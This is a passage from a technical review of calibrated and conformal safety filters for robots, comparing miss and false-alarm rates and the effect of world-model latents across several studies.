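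| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear model trained on outcomes | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance level. The constant predictor had the best expected calibration error (ECE) but could not separate failures from successes.

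ECE can also hide errors near the threshold, because it weights each bin by its number of cases. Suppose a model correctly predicts a risk close to zero for 980 of 1,000 actions. It predicts a 30% risk for the other 20, but they fail only 5% of the time. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, which looks excellent, but a filter that refuses actions with a predicted risk above 10% would wrongly refuse all 20.

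The choice of bins adds to the problem. Bins with equal numbers of cases can group moderate risks with very high ones, so that errors in opposite directions cancel. Bins of equal width avoid this but may contain few cases at high risk. Even 67 cases per bin, about what 1,000 predictions give when split equally among 15 bins, are too few to reliably distinguish a true risk of 10% from one of 5%. With that many cases, an observed failure rate near 10% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

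### Calibrating collision risk in a world model

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a world model to predict the risk of candidate actions before the robot acts. A VLA policy, a planner and a library of skills propose up to 16 short action sequences. For each sequence, the model predicts latents up to two seconds ahead, and small networks estimate progress and the probability of collision. Robot-specific fixed checks, such as joint limits and stopping distance, then remove any sequence that fails them. The robot executes the best-scoring sequence that remains, so it won't execute one that failed the checks even if the predicted probability of collision is wrong.

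Adding a calibration loss when training the model on LIBERO reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.04 but hardly changed the AUROC, which was 0.87 without the loss and 0.88 with it. The model's ranking was therefore already good without the loss, even though its probabilities were poor.

They also tested temperature scaling on 1,000 predictions from one trained model. It lowered the ECE from 0.072 to 0.052 and the Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079. Collisions made up 11.4% of these cases, so always predicting that rate would have given a Brier score of 0.101. The model's score before scaling was only slightly better, despite an AUROC of 0.887. About 12% of the examples involved collisions because the researchers collected failures from a deliberately under-trained policy, and a better policy would produce a different mix of cases.

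Better calibration had little measurable effect on the simulated robot's performance. Removing the calibration loss lowered the success rate by two percentage points, which is within the noise for 600 episodes. The framework depends mostly on a good ranking, because the fixed checks decide what is allowed. Adding the learned ranking to those checks raised the success rate from 55% to 62% and reduced the share of episodes where the robot got stuck from 17% to 9%. Collisions fell from 4% to 3%, too small a change to be conclusive.

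The paper's miss rates are harder to interpret. The threshold is meant to catch 90% of collisions, so random scores should miss about 10%, but the paper lists their miss rate as 88%.

### Confidence in VLA policies

Many VLA policies choose each movement from a list of options and assign a probability to every option. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether the average probability of the chosen options, calculated before the robot moves, predicts whether the robot will complete the task. They tested 22 combinations of policy and LIBERO task suite, with 500 trials each.

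OpenVLA's ECE ranged from 0.060 on a suite where the policy succeeded in 88% of trials to 0.381 on long tasks where it succeeded in 53%. Another policy, UniVLA, had an ECE of 0.162 on a suite where it succeeded in 97% of trials. Most of that error must be underconfidence, because predictions cannot exceed 100% and so cannot overstate a 97% success rate by much. A monitor that stopped every run with confidence below a high fixed threshold could therefore stop many runs that would have succeeded.

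Calibration improved until about halfway through a run, then levelled off or worsened. Zollo and Zemel explain that a policy can be confident about its next movement even after an irreversible mistake. They averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which lowered OpenVLA's expected calibration error on one suite from 0.088 to 0.053.

Rescaling a confidence score cannot help much if the score ranks runs badly. Godwin (2026) found in *CalVLA* that OpenVLA's raw confidence on long LIBERO tasks predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than chance. Retraining the policy to be more confident in successful runs than in failed ones raised the AUROC to 0.733, but average task success fell from 58% to 55%. A small linear model using the unchanged policy's internal features reached 0.644, and the test was too small to establish that retraining was better. Godwin measured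 only ranking and task success, so the results do not show whether the retrained policy's confidence is calibrated or would make a good alarm.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues left the policy unchanged and trained a separate predictor of success. Their method pushes each prediction towards the one made a step later, and only the last towards the final outcome, whereas conventional training pushes every prediction towards the outcome. On real Franka arms, the new method lowered the Brier score of one type of network on unseen tasks from 0.288 to 0.215. The data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so always predicting 50% would score 0.250, which is better than the conventionally trained network but worse than the new one.

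Huang and colleagues' real-robot results are weaker than their simulated ones. They made 151 runs with a Franka arm on three tasks and report an average ECE of 0.104. For each task, the last column below gives the Brier score of always predicting that task's success rate.

| Task | Successful runs | Brier score | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
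| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The comparison favors the constants because they are based on success rates known only after the runs. Still, the confidence scores did not outperform them on any task, so these data give little evidence that the method can predict which individual runs will fail.

A model can lose its calibration in a new setting. *RoboJev* (2026) tests a vision-language model that judges whether a robot has completed its task. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.032 on 268 attempts by a familiar type of arm and 0.148 on 459 attempts in unseen settings. There, it often gave successful attempts too low a probability of success, which would lead a monitor to reject good runs. The paper recommends labelling some local examples before choosing a threshold.

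Combining calibrated predictions can also produce an uncalibrated risk. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) simulates a navigating robot that combines predictions from separate modules. With a 5% risk threshold, treating the modules' errors as independent led to 43.3 collisions per 10,000 trials when the errors were strongly positively correlated, compared with 11.7 for a planner given the correlation. When the errors were strongly negatively correlated, treating them as independent made the robot stop for longer than necessary, averaging 10.8 steps instead of 6.7.

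### Calibration against a reference return

"Calibrated" has a third meaning in offline-to-online reinforcement learning, where a policy first learns from recordings and then improves through its own experience. It means that value estimates do not fall below the return, or total reward of a run, of a reference policy. Pessimistic training on the recordings can push the estimates far below the returns that the recorded behaviour earned. New actions may then look better than established good ones, and the policy can get worse. Cal-QL counters this by keeping the estimates from falling below the reference policy's return.

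*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends Cal-QL to driving. Training lowers an action's estimated value while it is above the recorded return, and this reduction fades smoothly once the estimate is below that return. A separate filter checks every action during learning. In simulation, the full method earned an average return of 352.3, compared with 338.0 without value calibration, and the filter corrected 0.72% of actions instead of 2.50%. The values estimate driving reward, so this kind of calibration does not turn them into failure probabilities.

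## Setting the refusal threshold from held-out data

An engineer who only wants to limit misses can use any score that tends to rise with danger, even one that isn't a calibrated probability, because split conformal calibration uses only the order of the scores. The engineer collects unsafe cases held out from training, scores them with the finished model, and chooses the threshold from the sorted scores. The method assumes that these cases and the next unsafe case are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cases drawn independently under the same conditions meet this assumption.

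### Bounding misses by rank

Suppose nine held-out unsafe actions have danger scores of 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70, 0.74, 0.82, 0.90 and 0.97, and a tenth unsafe action arrives. Its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. If the filter refuses every action that scores 0.48 or more, it accepts the new one only if that action's score ranks lowest or second lowest, so the chance of a miss is 2 in 10.

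The general rule starts from n unsafe cases and a target miss rate δ:

k = δ(n + 1), rounded down

The threshold is the k-th smallest score, and the filter refuses anything at or above it. It accepts a new unsafe case only if that case's score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, which has probability k/(n + 1), at most δ. Tied scores can only reduce the misses, because the filter refuses a score equal to the threshold. With a safety value, where low numbers mean danger, the engineer sets the threshold at the k-th highest value, and the filter refuses anything at or below it.

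For a target of 2%, k reaches 1 only when n is at least 49. With 49 cases, the threshold is the lowest score among them, so one hazard that looks harmless can make the filter very cautious. With 598 cases, δ(n + 1) is 11.98, which rounds down to k = 11 and gives a bound of 11/599, or 1.84%. One more case would raise k to 12 and the bound to exactly 2%. Rounding matters more in small sets. With 98 cases, k is still 1, so the bound is about 1% and the filter refuses more safe actions than a 2% target requires.

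Mootz and colleagues, who use this rule, require the score to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration cases. A model trained on those cases would probably score them as more dangerous than new hazards. The threshold would then be too high, so the filter would miss more hazards than the target allows.

### Bounding false alarms instead

The same argument works for safe cases. Given m safe cases and a target false alarm rate α, the engineer rounds α(m + 1) down to get k, sets the threshold at the k-th highest score, and refuses only actions that score above it. A new safe case then has at most an α chance of refusal. With 199 safe cases and a 5% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

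A threshold set to refuse about 5% of held-out safe actions does not limit misses. If the score were random noise, the filter would refuse about 5% of safe and unsafe actions alike, missing about 95% of hazards. But safe data is much easier to collect than unsafe data, and many detectors use it. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that conformal methods for detecting anomalies usually calibrate the false alarm rate. Runtime monitors calibrated on successful runs do the same.

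### When one threshold cannot meet both targets

A filter can keep both misses and false alarms low only if the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap little. In the invented example below, both groups have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the unsafe group has the higher mean. The third column uses the threshold that gives 2% misses, and the fourth uses the one that gives 5% false alarms.

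| Distance between the means | AUROC | False alarms at 2% misses | Misses at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 85% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 52% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 17% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 2.6% | 0.9% |

One threshold can meet both targets only if the means are at least 3.7 apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.996. A score with an AUROC of 0.92 ranks most pairs correctly, but a filter that uses it must refuse half of safe actions to catch 98% of hazards.

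More calibration data would only locate the threshold more precisely, so the engineer must improve the score or relax one of the targets. Mootz and colleagues found, for example, that filters with different image encoders refused different shares of safe actions at the same miss bound.

### Driver alerts and failed grasps

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied the rank rule to a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to come too close. An existing model predicts where other road users will move, and the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, weighted so that those in the car's direction of travel count as closer. They tested the system on nuScenes, a set of 952 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. They used one trajectory from each scene, which left only 50 to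 70 unsafe cases for calibration. Averaged over 100 random splits, the miss rate stayed within the bound and the false alarm rate was well below 1%.

A second test shows the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms more clearly. The system had to warn when a robot arm would fail to pick up an object, using a score from a neural network that predicts whether a grasp will succeed. With a 5% miss target, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. With a 10% target, it missed 10% and false alarms fell to 4%.

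Luo and colleagues then made the grasp score worse by mixing in random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound every time, but false alarms increased with the amount of noise. When the score was pure noise, the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps. A random score is unrelated to whether a grasp is good or bad, so a system that lets through only 5% of the bad grasps also lets through only about 5% of the good ones.

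The bound on the miss rate doesn't depend on how common failures are, because the rule uses only unsafe cases. Engineers can therefore collect failures deliberately, for instance by running a poorly trained policy. This would distort predicted probabilities, but the bound still holds if the failures are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those the robot will meet.

With fewer than the minimum number of unsafe cases, a warning system can meet its target miss rate only by raising many false alarms. If there are 24 cases and the target is 2%, a threshold at the lowest score guarantees only a miss rate of at most 1/25, or 4%. The system could halve that by also issuing warnings at random half the time, but it would then raise false alarms in at least half of all safe situations. Luo and colleagues prove that with n unsafe cases and a target of δ, any warning system that meets the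 target using only the order of the scores has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)δ. They find that about 1.5/δ − 1 unsafe cases are enough in practice, which is 29 for a 5% target and 74 for a 2% target.

### Learning from flights that a person stopped

People can easily recognise some failures that are hard to define in a formula. Feldman and colleagues had someone watch 200 simulated flights in which a camera-guided quadcopter tried to fly through a gate. The viewer stopped 45 flights when the drone seemed unlikely to make it through, and the researchers used the image from each of those moments as an unsafe example.

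The system scores each new camera image as its distance to the nearest unsafe example minus its distance to the nearest image from a safe flight. It computes both distances on compressed versions of the images. A low score means danger, so the system raises an alert when the score is at or below the threshold.

Because unsafe examples are scarce, Feldman and colleagues use all of them twice instead of setting some aside for calibration. They score each unsafe example against the others and apply the rank rule to the results. Strictly, exchangeability requires them to compare each example with the new image as well. Omitting that comparison can only make the distances larger, which raises the threshold and makes alerts more likely, so the miss bound still holds. With 30 unsafe examples and a 10% miss target, the system catches between 90% and 96.6% of unsafe moments on average.

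Reusing the data also allows lower target miss rates. In a simpler simulated task with 25 crashes, this method could guarantee a miss rate as low as 1/26 (3.8%), compared with 1/11 (9.1%) for a conventional classifier with 10 crashes held out for calibration. The nearest-neighbour score matched the best standard classifier, a random forest, and beat the others. A version that flagged any state far from the safe flights performed poorly, because new flights often started in unfamiliar states and set off false alarms.

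For the gate task, Feldman and colleagues repeatedly fitted the system to 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights and tested it on the remaining flights. The average miss rate stayed below the target with every image compression method. Principal component analysis, a simple linear method, produced fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

The miss bound applies to whole flights as well as single images. The viewer stops a flight at its first unsafe moment, so a flight that fails without an alert must have passed the check at that moment, which happens with probability at most δ. But a low false alarm rate per image can still interrupt many safe flights, because a safe flight must pass every check to avoid a false alarm.

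Engineers can use this result to choose δ, because the chance that a run fails without warning is at most δ times the share of runs that fail. For a test on a real quadcopter, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52. The team wanted at most 5% of flights to fail without warning, so they set δ to 0.05/0.52, or about 0.096.

### Changing the threshold after training

A safety value takes a long time to train, so it would be convenient to calibrate the threshold afterwards. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) depends on this. Its filter lets a user define a failure while the robot is in use by supplying an image of it, such as sweets pushed into the wrong corner of a table. The margin measures how much the current latent differs from that image's latent. Held-out pairs of images, labelled as similar or not, determine how similar a state must be to the supplied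 image to count as a failure.

They prove that raising the threshold on the value from 0 to c has the same effect as subtracting c from every margin and training again. The discounted training target is 1 − γ times the current margin plus γ times the lower of that margin and the best next value. Subtracting c from every margin and every next value therefore lowers the target by c, so the old value minus c is the only solution to the new equation.

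The theorem requires the trained value to satisfy the equation exactly. A real network's value does not, so the conformal guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the value that the filter uses. In a test with a simulated car, Agrawal and colleagues set the similarity threshold to catch 99.5% of image pairs with positions less than 0.5 m apart. The value function with that threshold accepted 8.2% of unsafe states and refused 3.4% of safe ones. A filter given the car's true position accepted 5.0% of unsafe states, which suggests that much of the error came from learning the value.

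The threshold did, however, control how cautious the filter was. When calibration pairs counted as similar only if they were within 0.3 m of each other, the same network refused 1.4% of safe states but accepted 14.5% of unsafe ones. On a real arm sweeping objects across a table, reducing the permitted share of missed pairs from 10% to 1% made the filter intervene earlier and keep the objects further from the forbidden area.

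Calibrating the value directly would close this gap, but it requires examples of states from which failure is unavoidable. Mootz and colleagues use their backup-based hazard labels instead, which lets them calibrate the same score the filter uses.

### A guarantee on average

A 2% miss bound limits the average miss rate over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. The true miss rate for a threshold set from one of them may be higher than 2%. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the binomial distribution gives the probability of this.

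| Unsafe cases | Threshold | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2% | Chance that it exceeds 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | lowest score | 37% | 22% |
| 149 | lowest score | 4.9% | 1.1% |
| 598 | 11th lowest | 35% | 3% |
| 598 | 7th lowest | just under 5% | 0.1% |

With 598 unsafe cases, the standard rule still produces a filter that misses more than 2% of hazards about a third of the time, but rarely by much. Having 95% confidence that this particular filter misses at most 2% requires at least 149 unsafe cases. With 598, the threshold must be set at the 7th-lowest score instead of the 11th to reach that confidence, which causes more false alarms.

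Luo and colleagues' results show this spread on a second set of driving scenes, with about 50 unsafe cases for calibration. For a 6% target, the miss rate had a variance of 0.0014 between splits. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target, although they call the variance very low. It is also weak evidence for their claim that misses are not strongly correlated, because they drew only one trajectory from each scene, which removed the most likely source of correlation.

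The bound is also an average over kinds of hazard. Suppose 90% of a robot's hazards involve furniture and the filter misses 0.5% of them, while the other 10% involve glass doors and it misses 15.5% of those. The overall miss rate is 2%, but the filter protects poorly against glass doors. Calibrating separately for each kind of hazard would fix this, though a 2% target would then require at least 49 cases of each.

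### Certifying only where the filter is reliable

Engineers can also choose a threshold first and then test the resulting filter's safety by running the robot with it many times and counting the failures. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses the average form of the guarantee, in which k failures in N runs bound the failure probability by (k + 1)/(N + 1). *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses the stricter form, which holds with a stated confidence for the particular set of runs.

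Hu's filter helps a simulated car avoid hitting someone crossing the road. The filter is not given the person's destination or whether they are walking or riding a Segway. An ordinary filter guards against the worst movement that any of these possibilities allows. Hu's filter also tracks how likely each possibility is and ignores movements that belong only to unlikely ones. In 1,000 trials against a simulated person who tried to cause a crash, the car stayed safe in 94.3% and finished its task in 99.8%. An ordinary learned filter was more cautious, but with it the car stayed safe in only 77.7% of trials and finished its task in 37.6%.

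The filter can fail when the car's guess about the person is wrong. Hu first tested it on 20,000 starting situations that the safety value rated as safe, using a low threshold of 0.1. The car failed in 438 runs, which certifies a safety rate of at least 97.34%, with a one in 100,000 chance that the sample was misleading. The car had misjudged the person in 475 runs and failed in 338 of them.

Raising the threshold everywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, the usual remedy, increased the certified rate to 98.7% but also excluded situations in which the car would have judged the person correctly. Hu instead trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the car's guesses would be correct, and certified the filter only where the classifier predicted they would be. With the threshold still at 0.1, failures fell to 107 in 20,000 and the certified rate rose to 99.21%.

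In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of situations. In each of these, the car would have to hand control to a human driver or use a more cautious filter, and any that would have gone well is a false alarm. Hu's method rejected fewer situations in total than a higher threshold that reached the same certified rate. Of the 107 remaining failures, 101 still involved a wrong guess about the person. Excluding uncertain guesses would have helped much less if most failures had come from errors in the value network.

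### Time steps are not separate cases

A robot that records 15 images a second can collect 598 unsafe images from a handful of crashes. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a new crash may look different from all the recorded ones, so these images are not 598 independent cases. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one trajectory per scene, and Feldman and colleagues by taking one image per flight.

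Correlation between the new cases does less harm, because the bound still holds for each case individually, but misses may cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but more to a company with a large fleet.

A bound on single steps can also allow failures in many runs. Suppose one proposed action in 50 is a hazard and the filter misses 2% of hazards. The robot then executes a hazardous action on 0.04% of its steps. If the steps were independent, 18% of 500-step runs would include at least one such action.

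Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, calibrated a safety filter for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. They used 500 recorded steps to find a bound that the error in their next-state predictions should exceed only 10% of the time, and added it to the filter's safety margin. The car kept the required distance throughout 88.9% of 2,400 simulated drives of up to 500 steps each. With a filter that had no calibrated margin but accounted for eight combinations of car weight, road slope and engine response, it did so in 99.0%. There were no collisions with either filter. The two filters also limit the car's approach in different ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of calibration, but it shows that a filter with a calibrated margin is not necessarily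 safer than one without.

Calibrating on whole drives would remove the mismatch between steps and runs, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a threshold derived from recorded drives changes the filter, and the new filter produces different drives. The engineer then has to record new drives or prove a separate bound.

### When the filter changes what the robot meets

A filter that overrides actions takes the robot to states it would not otherwise have visited, and some may be missing from the calibration data. Feldman and colleagues measured the effect with a quadcopter that had to fly past obstacles its planner did not know about. Without protection, it crashed in 52% of flights. They used 25 recorded crashes to mark a region as dangerous, with a target miss rate of 10%, and compared two ways of using the region.

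When the planner was forbidden to enter the marked region, the drone still crashed in 32% of flights. It flew around the region and hit the corners of obstacles, where the recordings contained few crashes. Crashes fell to 14% when the planner ran unchanged until its planned path entered the region, and a backup then steered the drone towards a recorded safe flight. Until the first alert, the drone behaved exactly as it had in the recordings, so the calibration still applied.

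New conditions can also raise the miss rate, even if the filter stays the same. In another test with a 5% miss target, Feldman and colleagues recorded crashes only from flights that began in one half of the room. The miss rate rose sharply as more of the new flights began in the other half. When a quarter of the recorded crashes came from that other half, the miss rate stayed near 5% however they split the new flights between the two halves.

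Hu's certification runs avoid part of the problem because the filter was already active in them. But the guarantee applies only to people who behave like the simulated opponent, and Hu assumes the filter's actions do not change how encounters unfold. Huriot and colleagues instead adjust the threshold while the robot runs, using adaptive conformal inference, which bounds the long-run average error.

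*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe enough, using records from the safe policy. An agent can't predict how the world will respond to the new policy, but it can calculate how much more often that policy will choose each action. Before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the new policy may choose no action more than β times as often as the safe policy does.

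Suppose the safe policy pushes an object slowly 90% of the time and quickly 10% of the time, while the new policy pushes slowly 30% of the time and quickly 70%. Slow pushes break something in 2% of cases and fast ones in 30%, so the breakage rate is 4.8% for the safe policy and 21.6% for the new one. Setting β to 1.2 limits the probability of a fast push to 0.12 and leaves that of a slow push at 0.30. After these are rescaled to sum to 1, 29% of pushes are fast and the breakage rate is 10%. A user who tolerates a 10% breakage rate could therefore set β as high as 1.2.

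The breakage rates are unknown in practice, so the method estimates them from recorded actions, giving more weight to those the limited policy would choose more often. It also adds a worst-case allowance for the next, unseen action. It starts with a very small β, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises it until the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance. The guarantee is slightly looser than the tolerance, by an amount that depends on how much β would change if one recorded case were replaced by another.

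Caution did not always reduce performance in Prinster and colleagues' experiments. In one simulated molecular design task, a language model proposed sequences, and more than 80% of them became unusable without the method. Moderate limits led to slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

None of their experiments involved a moving robot, and the theory does not transfer directly to one because it assumes that the agent's actions do not affect the distribution of situations it faces. A robot's next situation depends on its last action, so the assumption could hold for the starting conditions of whole runs but not for single steps. Treating a whole run as one action would require the probability of every action in it under both policies, and the weights could become extreme after a few hundred steps.

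## Why some representations force a filter to refuse safe actions

Two filters that miss the same share of hazards can refuse very different shares of safe actions, depending on what their latents contain. Suppose a robot pushes a ball along a corridor that sometimes has a block in it, and the latent is the same whether or not the block is there. The push is safe in the empty corridor and hazardous in the blocked one. A filter that reads only the latent and the proposed push can't distinguish the two cases, so it must either miss the hazard in the blocked corridor or raise a false alarm in the empty one. If it is calibrated to miss very few hazards, it will usually refuse the push in both.

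No component that reads only the latent can fix this. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves this and illustrates it with a cart that balances a pole on a four-metre track. The latent contains the pole's angle and angular speed but nothing about the cart. In one run the cart starts at rest in the middle of the track, and in another it starts 1.5 m from the middle and is already moving. The pole behaves identically in both runs, so the latents and the controller's actions are identical too. The first cart leaves the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second leaves at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. Leaving the cart's position out of the latent does not reduce prediction accuracy, so a monitor that looks for prediction errors raises no alarm. A longer history of latents would not help either.

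### Measuring the overlap

Neural encoders almost never map two camera images to exactly the same latent, so recorded data rarely show such a collision. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues instead sort recorded actions into cells of similar latents and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

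A filter that makes one decision per cell can accept none of the recorded hazards only if it refuses every cell that contains one. Each refusal also blocks the recorded safe actions in that cell. The overlap is the share of recorded safe actions that fall in these cells, so the filter must refuse at least that share. A filter that refuses these cells and no others reaches the minimum.

In this invented example, 100 safe actions and 20 hazards fall into three cells.

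| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 18 |

Cells B and C both contain hazards, so the overlap is 50 out of 100, or 50%. A filter that accepts no hazard must refuse both cells. If the engineer tolerates two misses among the 20 hazards, the filter can accept cell B, and its false alarm rate falls from 50% to 20%. A single hazard puts a whole cell into the overlap, so a few hazards in mostly safe cells can raise the overlap a lot.

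A trained classifier takes the latent itself as input and can treat actions in the same cell differently, so the bound does not apply to it. If the latent includes the ball's speed, and the ball was moving faster in the two hazards in cell B than in any of the 30 safe actions, a classifier could refuse the two hazards and accept all 30 safe actions. If the hazards differed from the safe actions only by a block that the latent omits, no classifier could separate them. The overlap is the same in both cases. It also depends on the size of the cells, and would be zero for any latent if every cell held a single action. It is therefore useful for comparing latents at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict a filter's false alarm rate.

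### Three encoders in one maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three latents in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball to a goal. Each episode has one randomly placed block, which appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and velocity. An action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. The researchers label an action hazardous when the ball hits the block or a wall, whether in the course of the five pushes or in the braking that follows them.

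The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, with an added loss for predicting the labels. The safety latent comes from a separate encoder that was trained only to judge safety and is not used for planning. To measure the overlap, the researchers divided each latent into 100 groups and the actions into nine. They then trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated its threshold for a 2% miss rate.

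| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| False alarms | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Misses, all hazards | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Misses, hazards caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The false alarm rates are far below the overlaps because the classifiers can give different answers within a cell and are allowed to miss 2% of hazards. The safety latent had by far the lowest overlap and about half the false alarms of the other two latents. Of those two, the one with slightly less overlap had slightly more false alarms. The experiment therefore has only one clear contrast, which is thin evidence that overlap predicts conservatism in general. The safety latent's overlap is still much the lowest with 200 groups, at 37% against 84–86% and 78–81% for the others.

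The last row of the table comes from a more direct test on 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair have the same ball, goal and action and differ only in the block's position, which makes the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. With the planner latent, the filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. It therefore made exactly one error per pair, as in the corridor with the hidden block, for a total of 484 false alarms and 116 misses.

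The planner latent and the jointly trained latent also left the robot less protected against the block. Their filters met the 2% bound on average because they caught nearly all the hazards involving walls, but they missed more than a tenth of those caused by the block.

Missing information cannot explain all of the false alarms, however. When the researchers gave the same small classifier the exact state, including the block's position, it still refused 25.9% of safe actions. It refused fewer with the safety latent, which cannot contain anything about the scene that the exact state lacks. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, study controllers for language models, but their way of separating the causes of error is useful here. They split a controller's excess loss into information missing from its input, limits on the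 decision rules it may use, and imperfect fitting. Only missing information requires a different input. The exact-state classifier's false alarms must come from its decision rules, its fitting, or a threshold that has to prevent misses. The safety latent probably helped partly by supplying the block's position and partly by presenting information in a form that a small classifier could use.

How much a poor latent costs depends on how strict the miss bound is.

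| Permitted misses | False alarms, planner latent | False alarms, jointly trained latent | False alarms, safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The safety latent loses its advantage when a filter is allowed to miss 20% of hazards, because the filter can then accept many of the hazards it cannot distinguish from safe actions.

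### Goals reached and walls touched

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them. The first two columns below cover those 109 episodes, and the contact columns cover all 150.

| Filter | Goal reached | Incompletion | Wall contact | Block contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
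| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter, while the share of episodes with a contact fell from 48% to 7%. With the other two latents, the filter stopped the ball before it reached most of its goals, but contact rates were lower, at 4% with the planner latent and 1% with the jointly trained one. Part of that difference may come from the stops, because a ball that the filter keeps braking has fewer chances to hit anything. The differences in contacts also amount to only a few episodes. The experiment shows that the safety latent gives many more goals for slightly more contacts, but not that it gives more goals at the same level of safety.

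The filters also differed in more than their latents. In these runs, the safety latent used a different classifier, which was trained together with its encoder and refused 19.4% of safe recorded actions instead of 16.1%. The encoders also differed in kind and size, with 20 numbers in the safety latent and 192 in each of the others. The researchers calibrated all the filters on random actions, so the miss bound does not formally cover the actions a planner proposes. They tested one maze with one world model, and trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent only once each.

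### Why a world model can leave out the block

The world model in the maze follows *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026). Models of this type learn to predict the next latent instead of the next image, and an extra loss term keeps the latents from all becoming the same. For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that this training can reach its lowest possible loss with an encoder that discards every unstable part of the motion, such as the fall of an unsupported pole. The remaining stable parts can be perfectly predictable on their own, so a low loss doesn't show that the encoder has kept the unstable ones.

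The remedy adds a network that must reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last latents of a short sequence, so the encoder has to keep information about whatever the actions can change. The maze model included this remedy but still left the block out of its latents, probably because pushing the ball does not move the block, so the network could reconstruct the pushes without information about it.

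Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped in the maze, but a similar step worked well for the cart and pole. *Latent Safety Filters* trained 30 pairs of small encoders, with one encoder in each pair given an extra loss that required the cart's position to be readable from the latent. By the median estimate, states with the same or nearly the same latent could differ in their distance from the end of the track by about 1.6 m without that loss and about 6 cm with it. The latent model's prediction error did not reflect the improvement, and was somewhat higher on average for the better encoders. The maze encoder may have benefited less because it had to extract a yes-or-no label from images, whereas these encoders read the physical state directly and had to reproduce an exact position.

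Training an encoder for safety can also make a filter more conservative. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares filters that keep a pre-trained image encoder fixed with filters that fine-tune it while learning the safety value. Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. However, in a task where a simulated car had to reach a goal among hazardous areas, it also reduced success for five of the six encoders. With the R3M encoder, the average time spent in a hazard fell from 73 to 49 steps per episode, but success fell from 86% to 32%.

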